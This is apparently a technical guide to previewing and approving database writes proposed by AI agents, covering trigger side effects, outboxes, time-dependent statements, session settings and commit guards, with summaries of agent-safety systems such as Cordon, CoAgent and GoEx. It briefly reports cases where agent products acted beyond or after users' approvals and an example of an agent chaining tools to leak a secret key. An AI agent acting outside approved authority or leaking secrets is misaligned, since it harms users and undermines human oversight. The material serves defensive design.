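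PostgreSQL's NOTIFY command is harder to preview. It sends a message to every program listening on a channel, and those programs might respond by refreshing a web page or printing a shipping label. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *NOTIFY*, the database delivers the message only if the transaction commits. The manual recommends putting NOTIFY in a statement-level trigger so that programmers can't forget it, but this also keeps it out of the statement the reviewer reads. Such a trigger sends its message even after an approved UPDATE that matched no rows. PostgreSQL has no view that lists a transaction's pending messages, so the wrapper can only report that the table has a trigger containing NOTIFY.

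A change feed doesn't need a trigger. It normally reads committed changes from the database's log and copies them to another system, such as a search index or a data warehouse. When the shop deletes 212 customers, the feed may also delete them from the shop's marketing system. If someone later restores the customers from a backup, they appear in the feed as new, and the marketing system might send them an introductory offer. On PostgreSQL, the view `pg_publication_tables` lists the tables published through built-in logical replication, and `pg_replication_slots` lists the consumers for which the server is keeping log data. The wrapper can use the first view to add a note such as "changes to this table also go to other systems", but neither view shows what those systems do with the changes.

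Many applications keep outgoing messages in an ordinary table called an outbox. The application adds a row for each email or refund in the same transaction as the change that requires it, and a separate worker program reads the committed rows and sends the messages. A preview never commits, so the worker doesn't read its rows. As with pg_net, the reviewer learns about the refund only if the wrapper reports the new row's contents.

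### Finding out what the triggers call

Before anyone relies on previews, someone should list the database's triggers and read their code. On PostgreSQL, this query is a starting point:

```sql
SELECT t.tgrelid::regclass AS table_name,
       t.tgname, p.proname, p.prosrc
FROM pg_trigger AS t
JOIN pg_proc AS p ON p.oid = t.tgfoid
WHERE NOT t.tgisinternal;
```

The last line leaves out the internal triggers that enforce foreign keys. The `prosrc` column contains each trigger function's source code, unless the function is written in C. Searching that code for `http_`, `dblink`, `NOTIFY` and `PROGRAM` will find the obvious external calls.

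The search misses indirect calls. The refund function might call `send_refund()`, which calls `http_post`. PostgreSQL doesn't record which functions a PL/pgSQL function calls, so someone has to follow the chain by hand. Column defaults can also call functions, so an INSERT into a table without triggers may still have an external effect.

Checking the installed extensions first saves time. If a database has none of `http`, `pg_net` or `dblink`, and none of its functions use an unrestricted language such as PL/Python, few routes to the outside remain apart from COPY, NOTIFY and change feeds. The reviewed list of triggers and functions becomes out of date as soon as someone adds a trigger, so the wrapper should compare it with the current ones and refuse to preview writes to a table if something has changed.

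### Disabling triggers and restricting permissions

The wrapper could turn off the refund trigger inside the preview:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders DISABLE TRIGGER refund_on_cancel;
```

The rollback turns the trigger on again, but until then PostgreSQL blocks all other writes to the orders table, so customers can't place orders during the preview. Setting `session_replication_role` to `replica` turns off ordinary triggers for one session without locking the table, but it also turns off the triggers that enforce foreign keys. A preview of the 212 deletions would then show no deleted orders and no constraint errors.

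If the preview disables triggers, its results can differ from those of the real write. A price of 9.999 that a trigger would have rounded stays unrounded, and customers whose deletion a trigger would have blocked appear among the deleted rows. Disabling only the triggers that make external calls reduces these errors. Even then, if the refund trigger also sets a `refunded_at` date, that change is missing from the report, so the wrapper should list every trigger it disabled.

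Alternatively, the preview can run under a database role that can't make external calls. PostgreSQL has no single permission for network access, so an administrator has to revoke the right to execute the `http` and `dblink` functions, which every user may have by default. The role also must not belong to `pg_execute_server_program` or `pg_write_server_files`, the built-in roles that let members run programs and write files on the server.

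With such a role, the refund trigger fails with a permission error and PostgreSQL cancels the UPDATE. No money moves, and the reviewer can see from the error that the statement would have made an external call, but the preview can't show anything further. Even under this role, a function marked SECURITY DEFINER may still make the call, because it runs with its owner's permissions. If a function catches the permission error and continues, the preview succeeds and the reviewer never learns about the refund. Blocking outgoing connections at the server's firewall would stop network calls from a SECURITY DEFINER function, but it would also block the real refund.

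### Listing pending effects from an outbox

It is usually better to change the trigger so that it doesn't make the call itself. The refund function can write to an outbox instead:

```sql
CREATE OR REPLACE FUNCTION refund_order() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO outbox (action, payload, idempotency_key)
  VALUES ('refund',
          jsonb_build_object('order', NEW.order_id,
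                             'amount', NEW.total),
          'refund-' || NEW.order_id);
  RETURN NEW;
END $$;
```

All triggers can now run normally during the preview. Before the rollback, the wrapper reads the new outbox rows and adds them to the report:

```text
Table     Updated   Change
orders          1   order 57130: status paid → canceled

To be sent after the commit
refund    order 57130    €80.00
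```

The employee who made the bank transfer would notice the second refund immediately. If someone approves the change anyway, the worker sends the refund request after the commit. If it crashes after sending the request but before marking the row as sent, it will send the request again when it restarts. The payment provider can use the idempotency key to ignore the repeat.

pg_net's queue serves much the same purpose but is less reliable. Supabase warns that the extension keeps its requests in unlogged tables, which lose their contents in a crash. The cancellation would then be permanent and the customer would never get the refund. An ordinary outbox table survives a crash together with the cancellation.

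An outbox doesn't suit a trigger that needs a response before it can continue, such as one that calls a fraud-detection service to decide whether to accept an order. The preview also shows only the request, not whether the payment provider will accept it or what else the provider will do in response. Those outcomes remain unknown until after the commit.

### Cordon and staged effects

An agent may have email, chat and file tools as well as a database, and it can combine them in harmful ways. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an outbox to everything an agent does during a task. In its example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and posts the summary to a Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they may leak the key.

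Cordon intercepts the agent's tool calls. It applies file changes to a "shadow" copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds outgoing messages and requests in an effect outbox. It also records which results the agent derived from which others. At the end, it checks the whole chain against its rules and the agent's permissions. If the check succeeds, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the approved messages; otherwise, it discards both.

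Each entry in the outbox has a destination, a reference to its content, an idempotency key and a status. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a message it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Once a message has left, Cordon can only record it and help someone compensate for the consequences.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks, each containing a risky action such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. An unprotected agent completed the risky action in every task, while Cordon stopped all 45 in time. Versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26.

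The comparison is somewhat biased in Cordon's favour. The researchers built the 45 tasks by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk that Cordon was designed to handle. Each type of defence therefore faced only five tasks, and the score of 14 doesn't show how well several defences would work together. On samples of harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0 percent with and 87.5 percent without on one, and 100 percent either way on the other).

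When every approval request was granted, Cordon raised the average time for a risky task from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds. When Cordon rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because many tasks ended early. In a separate test with 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon discarded the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly every time. Restoring the files with Git's `restore` command left a median of 73 differences, and no task could resume.

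Cordon would not have prevented the refund during the preview. It sits between the agent and the tools, so it can observe the single database call that makes the cancellation but not the web request, which starts inside the database server. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover tools with effects that Cordon can't observe. A shop therefore needs an outbox inside the database even if it stages the agent's other actions.

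### CoAgent and prepared undo steps

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume in *CoAgent* that many live systems can't hold changes back. For example, a command to a running server cluster has to take effect before the agent can see whether it worked. CoAgent therefore lets most writes happen immediately, after first making sure it can reverse them.

Every write tool in CoAgent has three parts. `prepare` saves whatever a reversal would need, `exec` makes the change, and `reverse` restores the earlier state. For a tool that drops a database, `prepare` first saves a copy of its structure and rows, because nothing could reconstruct them after the drop. CoAgent deletes the saved material when the agent's session commits.

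A few actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no possible `reverse`, so the developer marks these tools as unrecoverable. CoAgent is designed to let several agents work at the same time without spoiling each other's results. It gives the agents a fixed order at the start and refuses an unrecoverable call until every agent earlier in the order has committed. This prevents a payment based on data that another agent is about to change, but CoAgent then releases the call without asking anyone, so a payment that was wrong from the start still goes through.

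In ten workloads, each with two agents competing over the same data, CoAgent's results were correct in about 95 percent of trials, and it finished 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials succeeded. On 71 tasks in a server cluster, an agent with CoAgent's tools completed 63, compared with 45 for an agent that had only a command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tools, which gave the agent a kind of checklist of what to examine.

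By the end of the second test, CoAgent had built 12 writing tools, all with a working `reverse`. That is encouraging for cluster administration, where reversing a change often means restoring an old number, but it is little evidence about a shop's database. Reversing the cancellation would set order 57130 back to `paid` but wouldn't recover the refund. It could also do further harm if another trigger charges the customer's card whenever an order becomes paid.

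### Compensation

To reverse a payment, the shop has to make another payment, a step database researchers call compensation. The idea goes back to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem on sagas, which are long jobs made up of several transactions. If a saga fails, the system runs a compensating step for each completed transaction.

A rollback normally removes a change before other users can see it, whereas compensation comes after the first action has had consequences. If the shop charges a customer €80 by mistake and then refunds it, both payments appear on the customer's bank statement. The customer may be without the money for several days, and the payment provider may keep its fee. A mistaken refund is harder to correct because the shop has to charge the customer again, and the card may have expired or the customer may object. After a mistaken email, the shop can only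 send a correction.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes that agents' tools compensate automatically when a task fails. The tools would log each action before taking it and use idempotency keys to avoid repeating actions. This could help after a real failure, but it would be a poor basis for previews. If a wrapper previewed a refund by sending it and then charging the card again, the customer's statement would show both transactions for a change that nobody had approved.

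For each pending effect, the report can therefore include what correcting a mistake would require. The shop's report might read "refund of €80.00, recoverable only by charging the customer again". The people who run the payment system have to write this note in advance, because the database has no information about fees, expired cards or the customer's likely reaction.

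## Statements whose result depends on time, chance or session settings

An approved statement can change different rows from those in its preview even if the rollback was complete, no trigger contacted another system and nobody has edited the data since. Suppose the shop's database records when each visitor's login session was last active, and at 17:00 an agent proposes to delete the old ones:

```sql
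DELETE FROM sessions
WHERE last_seen < now() - interval '30 days';
```

An agent previews a statement at 17:00 that deletes idle sessions older than a cutoff calculated from the current time. The preview shows 1,200 deleted rows. The reviewer approves the statement at 09:00 the next morning, when the cutoff is 16 hours later. If 40 more idle sessions pass the cutoff each hour, the real run deletes 1,840 rows, 640 more than the preview showed. This hardly matters for login sessions, because the visitors only have to log in again. If the rows were unpaid orders, the shop would lose 640 orders that nobody had reviewed.

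### Clock functions

In PostgreSQL, `now()` returns the time at which the current transaction started. PostgreSQL's *Date/Time Functions and Operators* describes this as a feature because it gives all the changes in one transaction the same timestamp. This also helps in a preview, because if the wrapper counts the matching sessions before it deletes them, both statements use the same cutoff. But the real write happens in a new transaction, where `now()` returns 09:00.

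`clock_timestamp()` returns the current time at each call, so it advances while a statement runs. If the agent had used it here, PostgreSQL would recalculate the cutoff for every row. During a four-second deletion, a session that reaches 30 days in the third second would be deleted if PostgreSQL read its row last but kept if PostgreSQL read it first. Two runs could therefore delete different rows even with no pause between them. A third function, `statement_timestamp()`, is constant within a statement but can change between statements.

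In MySQL and MariaDB, `NOW()` returns the time the statement started, and `SYSDATE()` returns the time of the call. According to MariaDB, `NOW()` inside a trigger returns the time the triggering statement started.

One mistake with the clock is invisible in a preview because it only does harm later:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
ADD COLUMN created_at timestamptz DEFAULT 'now';
```

When an ALTER TABLE statement sets the default for an order's timestamp to `'now'`, PostgreSQL converts that text into a fixed time as soon as it parses the statement. The preview looks right, even if it includes a test order, because an order inserted in the same transaction gets the correct time. After the real run, every new order gets the time of the ALTER TABLE. With `DEFAULT now()`, PostgreSQL calls the function for each new order.

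### Month ends and time zones

Some time-based cutoffs move in large steps. An agent might delete abandoned shopping carts from previous months with the condition `created_at < date_trunc('month', now())`, which rounds the current time down to the start of the month. On 31 October, the preview lists carts from September and earlier. If the reviewer approves the deletion on 1 November, the real run also deletes every abandoned cart from October.

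A cutoff can even move backwards. When PostgreSQL subtracts a month, it keeps the day of the month, or uses the last day if the earlier month is too short. In 2027, one month before 17:00 on 30 March is therefore 17:00 on 28 February, and one month before 09:00 on 31 March is 09:00 on 28 February. If the sessions example used `interval '1 month'`, an approval the next morning would move the cutoff back eight hours, and the real run would delete 320 fewer sessions than the preview.

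The session's `TimeZone` setting also affects dates. Suppose the wrapper previews a deletion with the condition `created_at < current_date` at 00:30 on 8 July, in a session set to Berlin time. PostgreSQL uses midnight in Berlin, half an hour earlier, as the cutoff. In a session set to UTC, it is still 22:30 on 7 July, so the cutoff is midnight at the start of 7 July, 22 hours before the Berlin cutoff.

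Even `interval '30 days'` depends on the session's time zone, because PostgreSQL keeps the local time of day when it adds or subtracts days. In the manual's example, Denver's clocks went forward overnight in 2005, so adding 24 hours to noon on 2 April gave 13:00 on 3 April, while adding one day gave noon. For 30 days after such a change, database sessions set to Berlin time and UTC would calculate cutoffs an hour apart, a difference of about 40 login sessions in the login-session example.

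### Random values and ambiguous rows

If the shop wants to send vouchers to 100 customers chosen at random, the agent can sort the customers by `random()` and take the first 100. The reviewer checks the preview and finds no employees or closed accounts among them. The real run then draws a new sample. If the shop has 10,000 customers, the two samples will have only one customer in common, on average. Both contain 100 rows, so a row limit can't detect the difference.

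PostgreSQL's `gen_random_uuid()` returns a new identifier at every call, so the identifiers in a preview never exist in the real data. Neither do the sequence numbers that a rolled-back insert uses up. An agent may copy a previewed identifier into its next statement, which will then match no rows.

A LIMIT without an ORDER BY has a similar effect without any random function. MySQL accepts this statement:

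```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'canceled' LIMIT 500;
```

If the shop has 2,000 cancelled orders, a MySQL `DELETE` with `LIMIT 500` and no `ORDER BY` may delete any 500 of them, so the real run may delete different rows from the preview. PostgreSQL has no `LIMIT` for `DELETE`, but an agent can put one in a subquery. Two runs often read the rows in the same order, so the problem is easy to miss in testing. The order can change when the planner chooses a different index, or when PostgreSQL starts in the middle of a large table to share a scan with another query. Adding `ORDER BY created_at` helps only if no two orders have the same time. Adding the order number as a second sort column breaks any ties.

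A joined UPDATE can be ambiguous in the same way. When the agent merged duplicate accounts holding €20 and €5, PostgreSQL would add only one of the amounts and didn't guarantee which, so the preview could add €20 and the real run €5. Similarly, if an agent updates prices from a supplier's list that contains an old and a new price for the same lamp, the preview may show the new price and the real run may store the old one. PostgreSQL's MERGE is safer here because it stops with an error if it would update the same row twice.

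MySQL also warns about INSERT statements with an ON DUPLICATE KEY UPDATE clause on tables with several unique keys. If the agent inserts a customer with one existing customer's number and another's email address, the row that MySQL updates depends on the order in which it checks the keys.

### Differences between sessions

The preview and the real write may use different connections with different settings. The most serious difference is usually the role, the database account under which a statement runs. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can use a row-level security policy to limit which rows of a table each role can see and change. Suppose the shop sells in Germany and France, and a policy restricts the agent's role to French orders. A preview that deletes all cancelled orders shows 90 rows, all French. If the wrapper then runs the approved statement as the table's owner, the policy normally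 doesn't apply, and PostgreSQL also deletes the cancelled German orders. Previewing under a special role without network access carries the same risk.

A statement that refers to a table only as `orders` may also reach the wrong table. A PostgreSQL database can contain several schemas (named groups of tables), and the `search_path` setting determines the order in which the server searches them. If the preview's path is `staging, shop` and the real run's path is `shop`, the reviewer approves a deletion of test orders but the wrapper deletes real ones. The default path starts with a schema named after the current user, if one exists, so a change of role can also change which table the statement reaches. By default, PostgreSQL looks for temporary tables before all others, so a leftover temporary table named `orders` hides the real one.

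Dates written as text are another trap. Depending on the `DateStyle` setting, PostgreSQL reads `'01/02/2027'` as either 2 January or 1 February.

Triggers can read any of these settings, as well as the clock. For example, a trigger might add a €10 fee if a customer cancels an order less than 24 hours before delivery. If the agent previews the cancellation at 17:00 and runs it at 09:00 the next day, the preview can show no fee but the customer is charged €10, even though the agent's statement only changes the order's status and contains no clock function.

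The wrapper can prevent most of these differences by sending the same settings at the start of both transactions:

```sql
SET LOCAL ROLE agent_writer;
SET LOCAL search_path = shop, pg_temp;
SET LOCAL TimeZone = 'Europe/Berlin';
SET LOCAL DateStyle = 'ISO, DMY';
```

Putting `pg_temp` last in `search_path` makes PostgreSQL search temporary tables only after the shop's own tables. If a policy or trigger reads a custom setting, such as the current branch's number, the wrapper has to set that too. The report should include the role and the other settings, because a correct list of French orders is only useful if the reviewer knows that the statement can't reach the German ones.

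### PostgreSQL's volatility labels

PostgreSQL gives every function one of three labels, which help the planner decide when it can reuse a result. begriffs open source's *Function Volatility Categories*, a copy of a page from the PostgreSQL 18 manual, defines them as follows:

- An immutable function always returns the same result for the same arguments and can't change the database.
- A stable function can't change the database either, but its result is only guaranteed to stay the same within one statement.
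- A volatile function can return a different result at every call and can do anything, including changing data.

The wrapper can look up a function's volatility label in the `provolatile` column of the system catalog `pg_proc`. It should flag both stable and volatile functions, because `now()` is stable and a check for volatile functions alone would miss the sessions example.

A preview needs a result that holds until the approved statement has run, which might be 16 hours later. PostgreSQL has no label for that. `IMMUTABLE` means the result holds forever, and `STABLE` means it holds within a single statement. Conway pointed out this gap in *Policy on IMMUTABLE functions and Unicode updates* and suggested adding categories in between.

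The lookup has to cover special syntax and operators as well as function calls. For example, the parser treats `CURRENT_DATE` as special syntax, not as an ordinary function call. Operators get their labels from the functions that implement them. The minus sign in the sessions example is labeled stable because the result of subtracting days depends on the time zone.

The labels can be wrong, because PostgreSQL largely trusts whoever wrote the function. A function is volatile unless its author chose another label, so the wrapper will flag many harmless functions. The more dangerous error is an immutable label on a function that depends on a setting, which the manual describes as common for functions that handle times. Built-in functions can be mislabelled too. Dunstan explains in *Fix the volatility setting of json{b}_strip_nulls* that PostgreSQL 18 accidentally changed two JSON functions from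 immutable to stable, which would cause only false alarms in a preview. Lane acknowledges in *Fix volatility marking of timestamptz_trunc_zone* that PostgreSQL has always treated `AT TIME ZONE` as immutable, although time zone definitions occasionally change. Such a change would rarely affect a statement approved the next morning.

A function's volatility label can also change what a statement does. Suppose a function counts the customers who share an email address, and an agent deletes every customer for whom the count is above one. If the function is labeled volatile, it counts only the customers that the statement has not yet deleted, so one customer per address remains, and which one depends on the order in which PostgreSQL processes the rows. If the function is labeled stable, it reads the table as it was when the statement started, so PostgreSQL deletes every customer who shares an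 address.

### MySQL's list of unsafe statements

MySQL replication, in which one server copies its changes to others, raises almost the same question. In the statement-based form, the source server sends the SQL text and each replica runs it again. MySQL classifies a statement as unsafe if the replica might get a different result. Unsafe statements include updates with LIMIT and statements that call `RAND()`, `UUID()`, `USER()` or `SYSDATE()`. They also include statements that call any loadable function, which is compiled code that users add to the server, because MySQL can't check what the function does.

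However, MySQL treats `NOW()` as safe, explaining that the source's log includes the original time, so `NOW()` returns the same time on the replica. The sessions example would therefore pass the check, even though an approved statement normally has no record of the original time.

| Cause of a different result | PostgreSQL's label | MySQL's list |
|---|---|---|
| `now()` or `NOW()` | Stable | Treated as safe |
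| `clock_timestamp()` or `SYSDATE()` | Volatile | Unsafe |
| `random()` or `RAND()` | Volatile | Unsafe |
| Current user | Stable | Unsafe |
| Update with LIMIT | None | Unsafe |
| Joined update that matches a row twice | None | Not listed |

MySQL's check is more useful than PostgreSQL's volatility labels when a statement fires a trigger. In mixed logging, which records statements where that is safe and row changes elsewhere, MySQL marks the whole statement as unsafe if a trigger or stored procedure it invokes contains something unsafe. PostgreSQL's label for a trigger function is little help because nearly all trigger functions are volatile.

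The wrapper can't rely on MySQL's warnings, though, because MySQL issues them only with statement-based logging, and MySQL's *Binary Logging Formats* gives row-based logging as the default. Switching formats requires special privileges, and the setting is expected to be removed in a future version. It is more practical to build the list into the wrapper's parser and add `NOW()` and the other clock functions to it.

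The list also produces false alarms. According to MariaDB's *Unsafe Statements for Statement-based Replication*, a known bug makes the server flag updates with LIMIT as unsafe even if they have an ORDER BY. The page calls such updates deterministic, but that is true only if the sort leaves no ties.

Running each preview twice and comparing the results would expose most random functions. It would probably miss dependence on the current time, since at 40 sessions an hour only one crosses the cutoff every 90 seconds.

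### Replacing changing values with fixed ones

Once the wrapper has found a clock function, it can calculate the value and put it into the statement before the preview:

```sql
DELETE FROM sessions
WHERE last_seen < '2026-09-07 17:00:00+02';
```

The reviewer sees this version and the wrapper runs the same text after approval, so the cutoff is the same as in the preview. The 640 sessions that have passed the 30-day limit since then can wait for the next clean-up. The wrapper should store the complete cutoff, including its offset from UTC, because a fixed time of 17:00, minus 30 days, would still depend on the database session's time zone.

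Rewriting the statement doesn't affect clock functions inside triggers. On MySQL, the wrapper can make every `NOW()` in the session, including those in triggers, return the time of the preview by setting the session's `timestamp` variable to that time. `SYSDATE()` ignores the variable unless the server was started with `--sysdate-is-now`. The wrapper must reset the variable afterwards, or `NOW()` will keep returning the preview time for the connection's next user. PostgreSQL has no such setting.

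For random values, MySQL's manual suggests saving the result in a variable and using the variable in the statement. This works for one identifier, but the manual describes it as difficult or impracticable for a large or unknown number of rows. PostgreSQL's `setseed()` makes `random()` return the same series of numbers in both runs. The numbers may still go to different rows if PostgreSQL reads the rows in a different order, and `gen_random_uuid()` is unaffected by the seed. The wrapper can instead save each value generated in the preview with its row. It should not show secret values, such as voucher codes or password-reset tokens.

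A fixed time can also be the wrong one. Suppose an agent notices suspicious logins and proposes to lock a customer's account for an hour:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET locked_until = now() + interval '1 hour'
WHERE customer_id = 4711;
```

If the wrapper fixes the time at 17:00 for a one-hour account lock and the reviewer approves the change at 09:00 the next day, the database stores a lock that expired at 18:00 the day before. The write succeeds and changes exactly the row in the preview, but the account stays open. Fixing the times that select rows is therefore usually better than fixing the times that a statement stores. The stored times can be calculated when the statement runs and described in the report with a note such as "one hour after execution".

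A fixed cutoff doesn't suit every request. If an agent is asked to extend all vouchers that are still valid, a fixed cutoff would also extend those that expired overnight. When a request depends on conditions at the moment of execution, the wrapper should run a new preview at 09:00 and ask the reviewer again. In the first example, about 10 more sessions will have crossed the cutoff if the reviewer answers within 15 minutes, compared with 640 overnight.

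## Changes by others between the preview and the commit

At 17:00, the agent proposes to cancel the shop's abandoned orders:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'canceled' WHERE status = 'unpaid';
```

The preview lists 64 orders. A reviewer checks that all 64 customers have ignored a payment reminder, and approves the change at 09:00 the next morning. During the night, three of these customers pay, and three other people place orders without paying yet. When the wrapper runs the statement again, PostgreSQL reports 64 changed rows, as in the preview. But three of the cancelled orders are the new ones, whose customers never received a reminder.

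The statement contains no clock function or random value, and the wrapper has used the same settings both times, so only the data has changed. The wrapper can prevent this by keeping the preview's transaction open until the reviewer answers. Alternatively, it can roll back as usual and check that the approval still fits the data when it runs the statement again.

### Keeping the transaction open

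If the transaction stays open during the review, approval triggers a COMMIT and rejection triggers a ROLLBACK. The database commits exactly the 64 changes the reviewer saw, and orders placed overnight are unaffected because the UPDATE has already run. However, nobody else can change those 64 orders until the transaction ends.

GoEx, an early system for running agents' actions, offered this method. In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it "versioning" and say it guarantees a clean reversal but has higher overhead. Their alternative, "reversal", commits the agent's statement immediately and has a language model write a second statement that undoes it if the user objects. Other users don't have to wait, but the undo statement may be wrong. For the cancellations, a model might write `UPDATE orders SET status = 'unpaid' WHERE status = 'canceled'`, which would also reopen every order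 the shop had cancelled in earlier years. GoEx first tests the undo statement on a minimal database that the model also writes, and this test would pass if that database contained no older cancellations. Patil and colleagues describe the trade-off but don't measure it.

A rollback preview lets other users keep working while the reviewer decides, and nothing becomes permanent without approval. But the approved statement has to run a second time, on data that may have changed since the preview.

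Another problem with keeping the transaction open is that the lock preserves the rows the reviewer saw but doesn't stop customers from paying. When one of the 64 customers pays at 20:00, the payment program tries to update the order, and PostgreSQL makes it wait for the preview's transaction to end. If the program gives up, the shop has the money but its orders table doesn't show the payment. If the program waits until 09:00, PostgreSQL commits the cancellation first and then lets the program update an order that the warehouse considers cancelled.

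If the connection fails overnight, PostgreSQL rolls the transaction back, and there is nothing left to commit when the reviewer approves it. An open transaction therefore suits decisions that take seconds, such as automatic checks. It is a poor fit for human review because the reviewer may be away, and long-held locks also put load on a busy database.

### Approvals that work only once

A wrapper that runs the statement again needs a commit guard, a condition it checks as part of the real write. If the approved circumstances no longer hold, the guard stops the write. As one such guard, the wrapper stores the approved statement and issues a single-use token to run it, so the agent can't repeat it by mistake. A second run would not affect the cancelled orders, but it would turn a 10 percent price rise into a 21 percent rise.

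PerSQL's *Propose / apply* documents a commercial version of this. The server checks a proposed statement with EXPLAIN, estimates the number of affected rows with a SELECT COUNT, and returns a token that works only for the same database and login. The token expires after ten minutes by default and an hour at most. PerSQL describes no second count when the caller redeems the token, so changes other users make in the meantime would go unnoticed. The token ties the real write to the proposal, but it doesn't prove that a person approved the statement, because the caller receives it before any approval. An agent could redeem it straight away unless a separate rule prevents that.

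The reviewer can also withdraw approval before the commit. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, points out that this doesn't alter the resource the approval covers. If the shop's manager decides at 08:00 to give customers another week, all 64 orders may still match the preview, so a guard that checks only the orders would let the cancellation through.

This has happened in real products, though with commands and files rather than database rows. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed security advisories for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, the user's approval remained in force after circumstances changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, run an approved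 action without rereading the approval policy or any outside data.

If the approvals are in the same database as the orders, the wrapper can check and use up the approval in the same transaction as the real write:

```sql
UPDATE approvals SET used_at = now()
WHERE approval_id = 318
  AND used_at IS NULL
  AND revoked_at IS NULL
  AND expires_at > now();
```

If PostgreSQL reports `UPDATE 0`, the wrapper rolls back. The row lock forces simultaneous changes to the approval to happen one at a time. If two copies of the wrapper try to use the approval at once, the second waits for the first and then finds `used_at` filled in. If the manager withdraws the approval at the same moment, the withdrawal stops the write if it takes effect first and otherwise comes too late.

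An approval in a separate system is harder to check, because the manager could withdraw it between the check and the commit. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation for one exact change, and the database uses up the reservation together with the write. This shortens the period in which a withdrawal can be missed but doesn't eliminate it, because the reservation stays valid until it expires. *Guarded Commits* (2026) also has the software check a record of approvals at the moment of the commit. An audit log isn't enough for this, because it records past actions and doesn't stop the next one.

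The wrapper must also check that a single approval is both still valid and a match for the current list of orders. Suppose the manager approves a list on Monday, approves a revised list on Tuesday, and then withdraws Tuesday's approval. If the wrapper checked the two conditions separately, Monday's approval would satisfy the first and Tuesday's would satisfy the second, even though no valid approval covers the current list.

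### Why an equal row count proves little

The simplest guard on the data compares the number of rows in the real run with the number in the preview. If the numbers differ, that is evidence that something has changed, and the wrapper can roll back and start again. Equal numbers are much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, as the 64 cancellations show. Orders leave the unpaid group when customers pay, and new customers add orders to it, so its members can change while its size stays the same.

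This coincidence is not rare. Suppose that about three customers pay each night and about three new unpaid orders arrive, with both numbers varying independently and at random (in a Poisson distribution). On roughly one night in six, the two numbers will be equal and not zero, so the row count will be correct even though the list is wrong.

The count also doesn't show whether values have changed. If an agent proposes to raise 64 prices by 10 percent and a colleague makes the same increase by hand during the night, the real run matches the same 64 products and raises their prices again.

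### The approved rows and their old values

A stronger guard limits the real write to the rows that the reviewer saw. The wrapper saves the order numbers from the preview, together with the old values, in a table named `approved_orders` and then runs this:

```sql
UPDATE orders AS o
SET status = 'canceled'
FROM approved_orders AS a
WHERE o.order_id = a.order_id
  AND o.status = a.old_status
RETURNING o.order_id;
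```

PostgreSQL changes 61 orders. It skips the three new ones because they aren't on the list, and the three paid ones because they no longer have their old status. The row count is useful here because only approved rows can match. A count of 64 would mean that every order on the list still had the status the reviewer saw.

Comparing the old status is essential, because a statement that matched on order numbers alone would cancel the three orders that customers had paid for overnight, and the shop's refund trigger would then send the money back. If an old value may be null, the wrapper should compare with `IS NOT DISTINCT FROM`, because in SQL one null doesn't equal another, so the row would never match with `=`.

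Whether to commit the 61 changes depends on the task. If the agent is cancelling abandoned orders, cancelling 61 is as valid as cancelling 64. But if it is moving store credit between accounts, skipping a few rows could remove credit from one account without adding it to another, so the wrapper should commit all the changes or none.

The document database OMGDB saves such a list. According to OMGDB's *Agent-Safe Mutations*, a plan contains the identifier of each matching document and its full contents before and after the change. The `apply` command later replaces every document on the list in one transaction. The documentation mentions no check that the documents still match their saved "before" versions. Without one, if a customer corrected a delivery address after the plan was made, `apply` would restore the old address, because it replaces the whole document. The plan file already contains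 the data needed for this check.

The wrapper can check a row's version number instead of its old values. The number goes up whenever anyone changes the row, so the wrapper only has to save one number for each order and add `AND o.version = a.version` to the statement. This check also detects changes that cancel each other out. If a customer pays and the bank then reverses the payment, the order is unpaid again with all its old values, but its version has gone up by two. Because the customer tried to pay, the reviewer may no longer regard the order as abandoned.

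But a version number also goes up when a clerk fixes a typo in a delivery note. If the shop's staff edit orders all day, a guard based on versions will stop many writes that are still correct.

### Conditions on the facts behind the approval

The wrapper can instead check only the facts that justified the change. The reviewer approved the cancellations because the orders were unpaid and the customers had ignored a reminder, so the real statement can require both:

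```sql
  AND o.status = 'unpaid'
  AND o.reminded_at IS NOT NULL
```

A corrected typo doesn't affect either condition. If the wrapper left out the list of approved orders, these conditions would still protect the three customers who had just placed an order, because none of them has received a reminder. A condition that depends on the time needs a fixed cutoff, like the one for idle sessions.

Someone has to know which facts the approval depends on and write them down. The agent's statement includes the unpaid status but not the reminders, which the reviewer checked separately. If nobody adds a condition for the reminders, the wrapper can't derive one from the approval.

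### What serializable isolation protects

Databases protect against changes by others through isolation. PostgreSQL's default level, READ COMMITTED, gives each statement a new snapshot of the data, while REPEATABLE READ, which the wrapper uses for its previews, keeps one snapshot for the whole transaction.

SERIALIZABLE, the strictest level, guarantees that the committed transactions have the same result as if they had run one at a time in some order. Suppose the shop must always have at least one administrator and currently has two. Two agents each count the administrators, find two, and remove a different one. Under REPEATABLE READ, both can commit because they have changed different rows, leaving the shop with no administrator. Under SERIALIZABLE, PostgreSQL detects the conflict and stops one transaction with an error. That agent tries again, counts one administrator, and has to keep that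 account.

Running both the preview and the real write under SERIALIZABLE would not protect the 64 orders. The preview ended at 17:00, the customers paid during the night, and the real write started at 09:00. These transactions ran one at a time, so PostgreSQL has no conflict to detect. The reviewer's decision connects the real write to the preview, but PostgreSQL has no record of that connection, and a rolled-back transaction places no limits on later ones.

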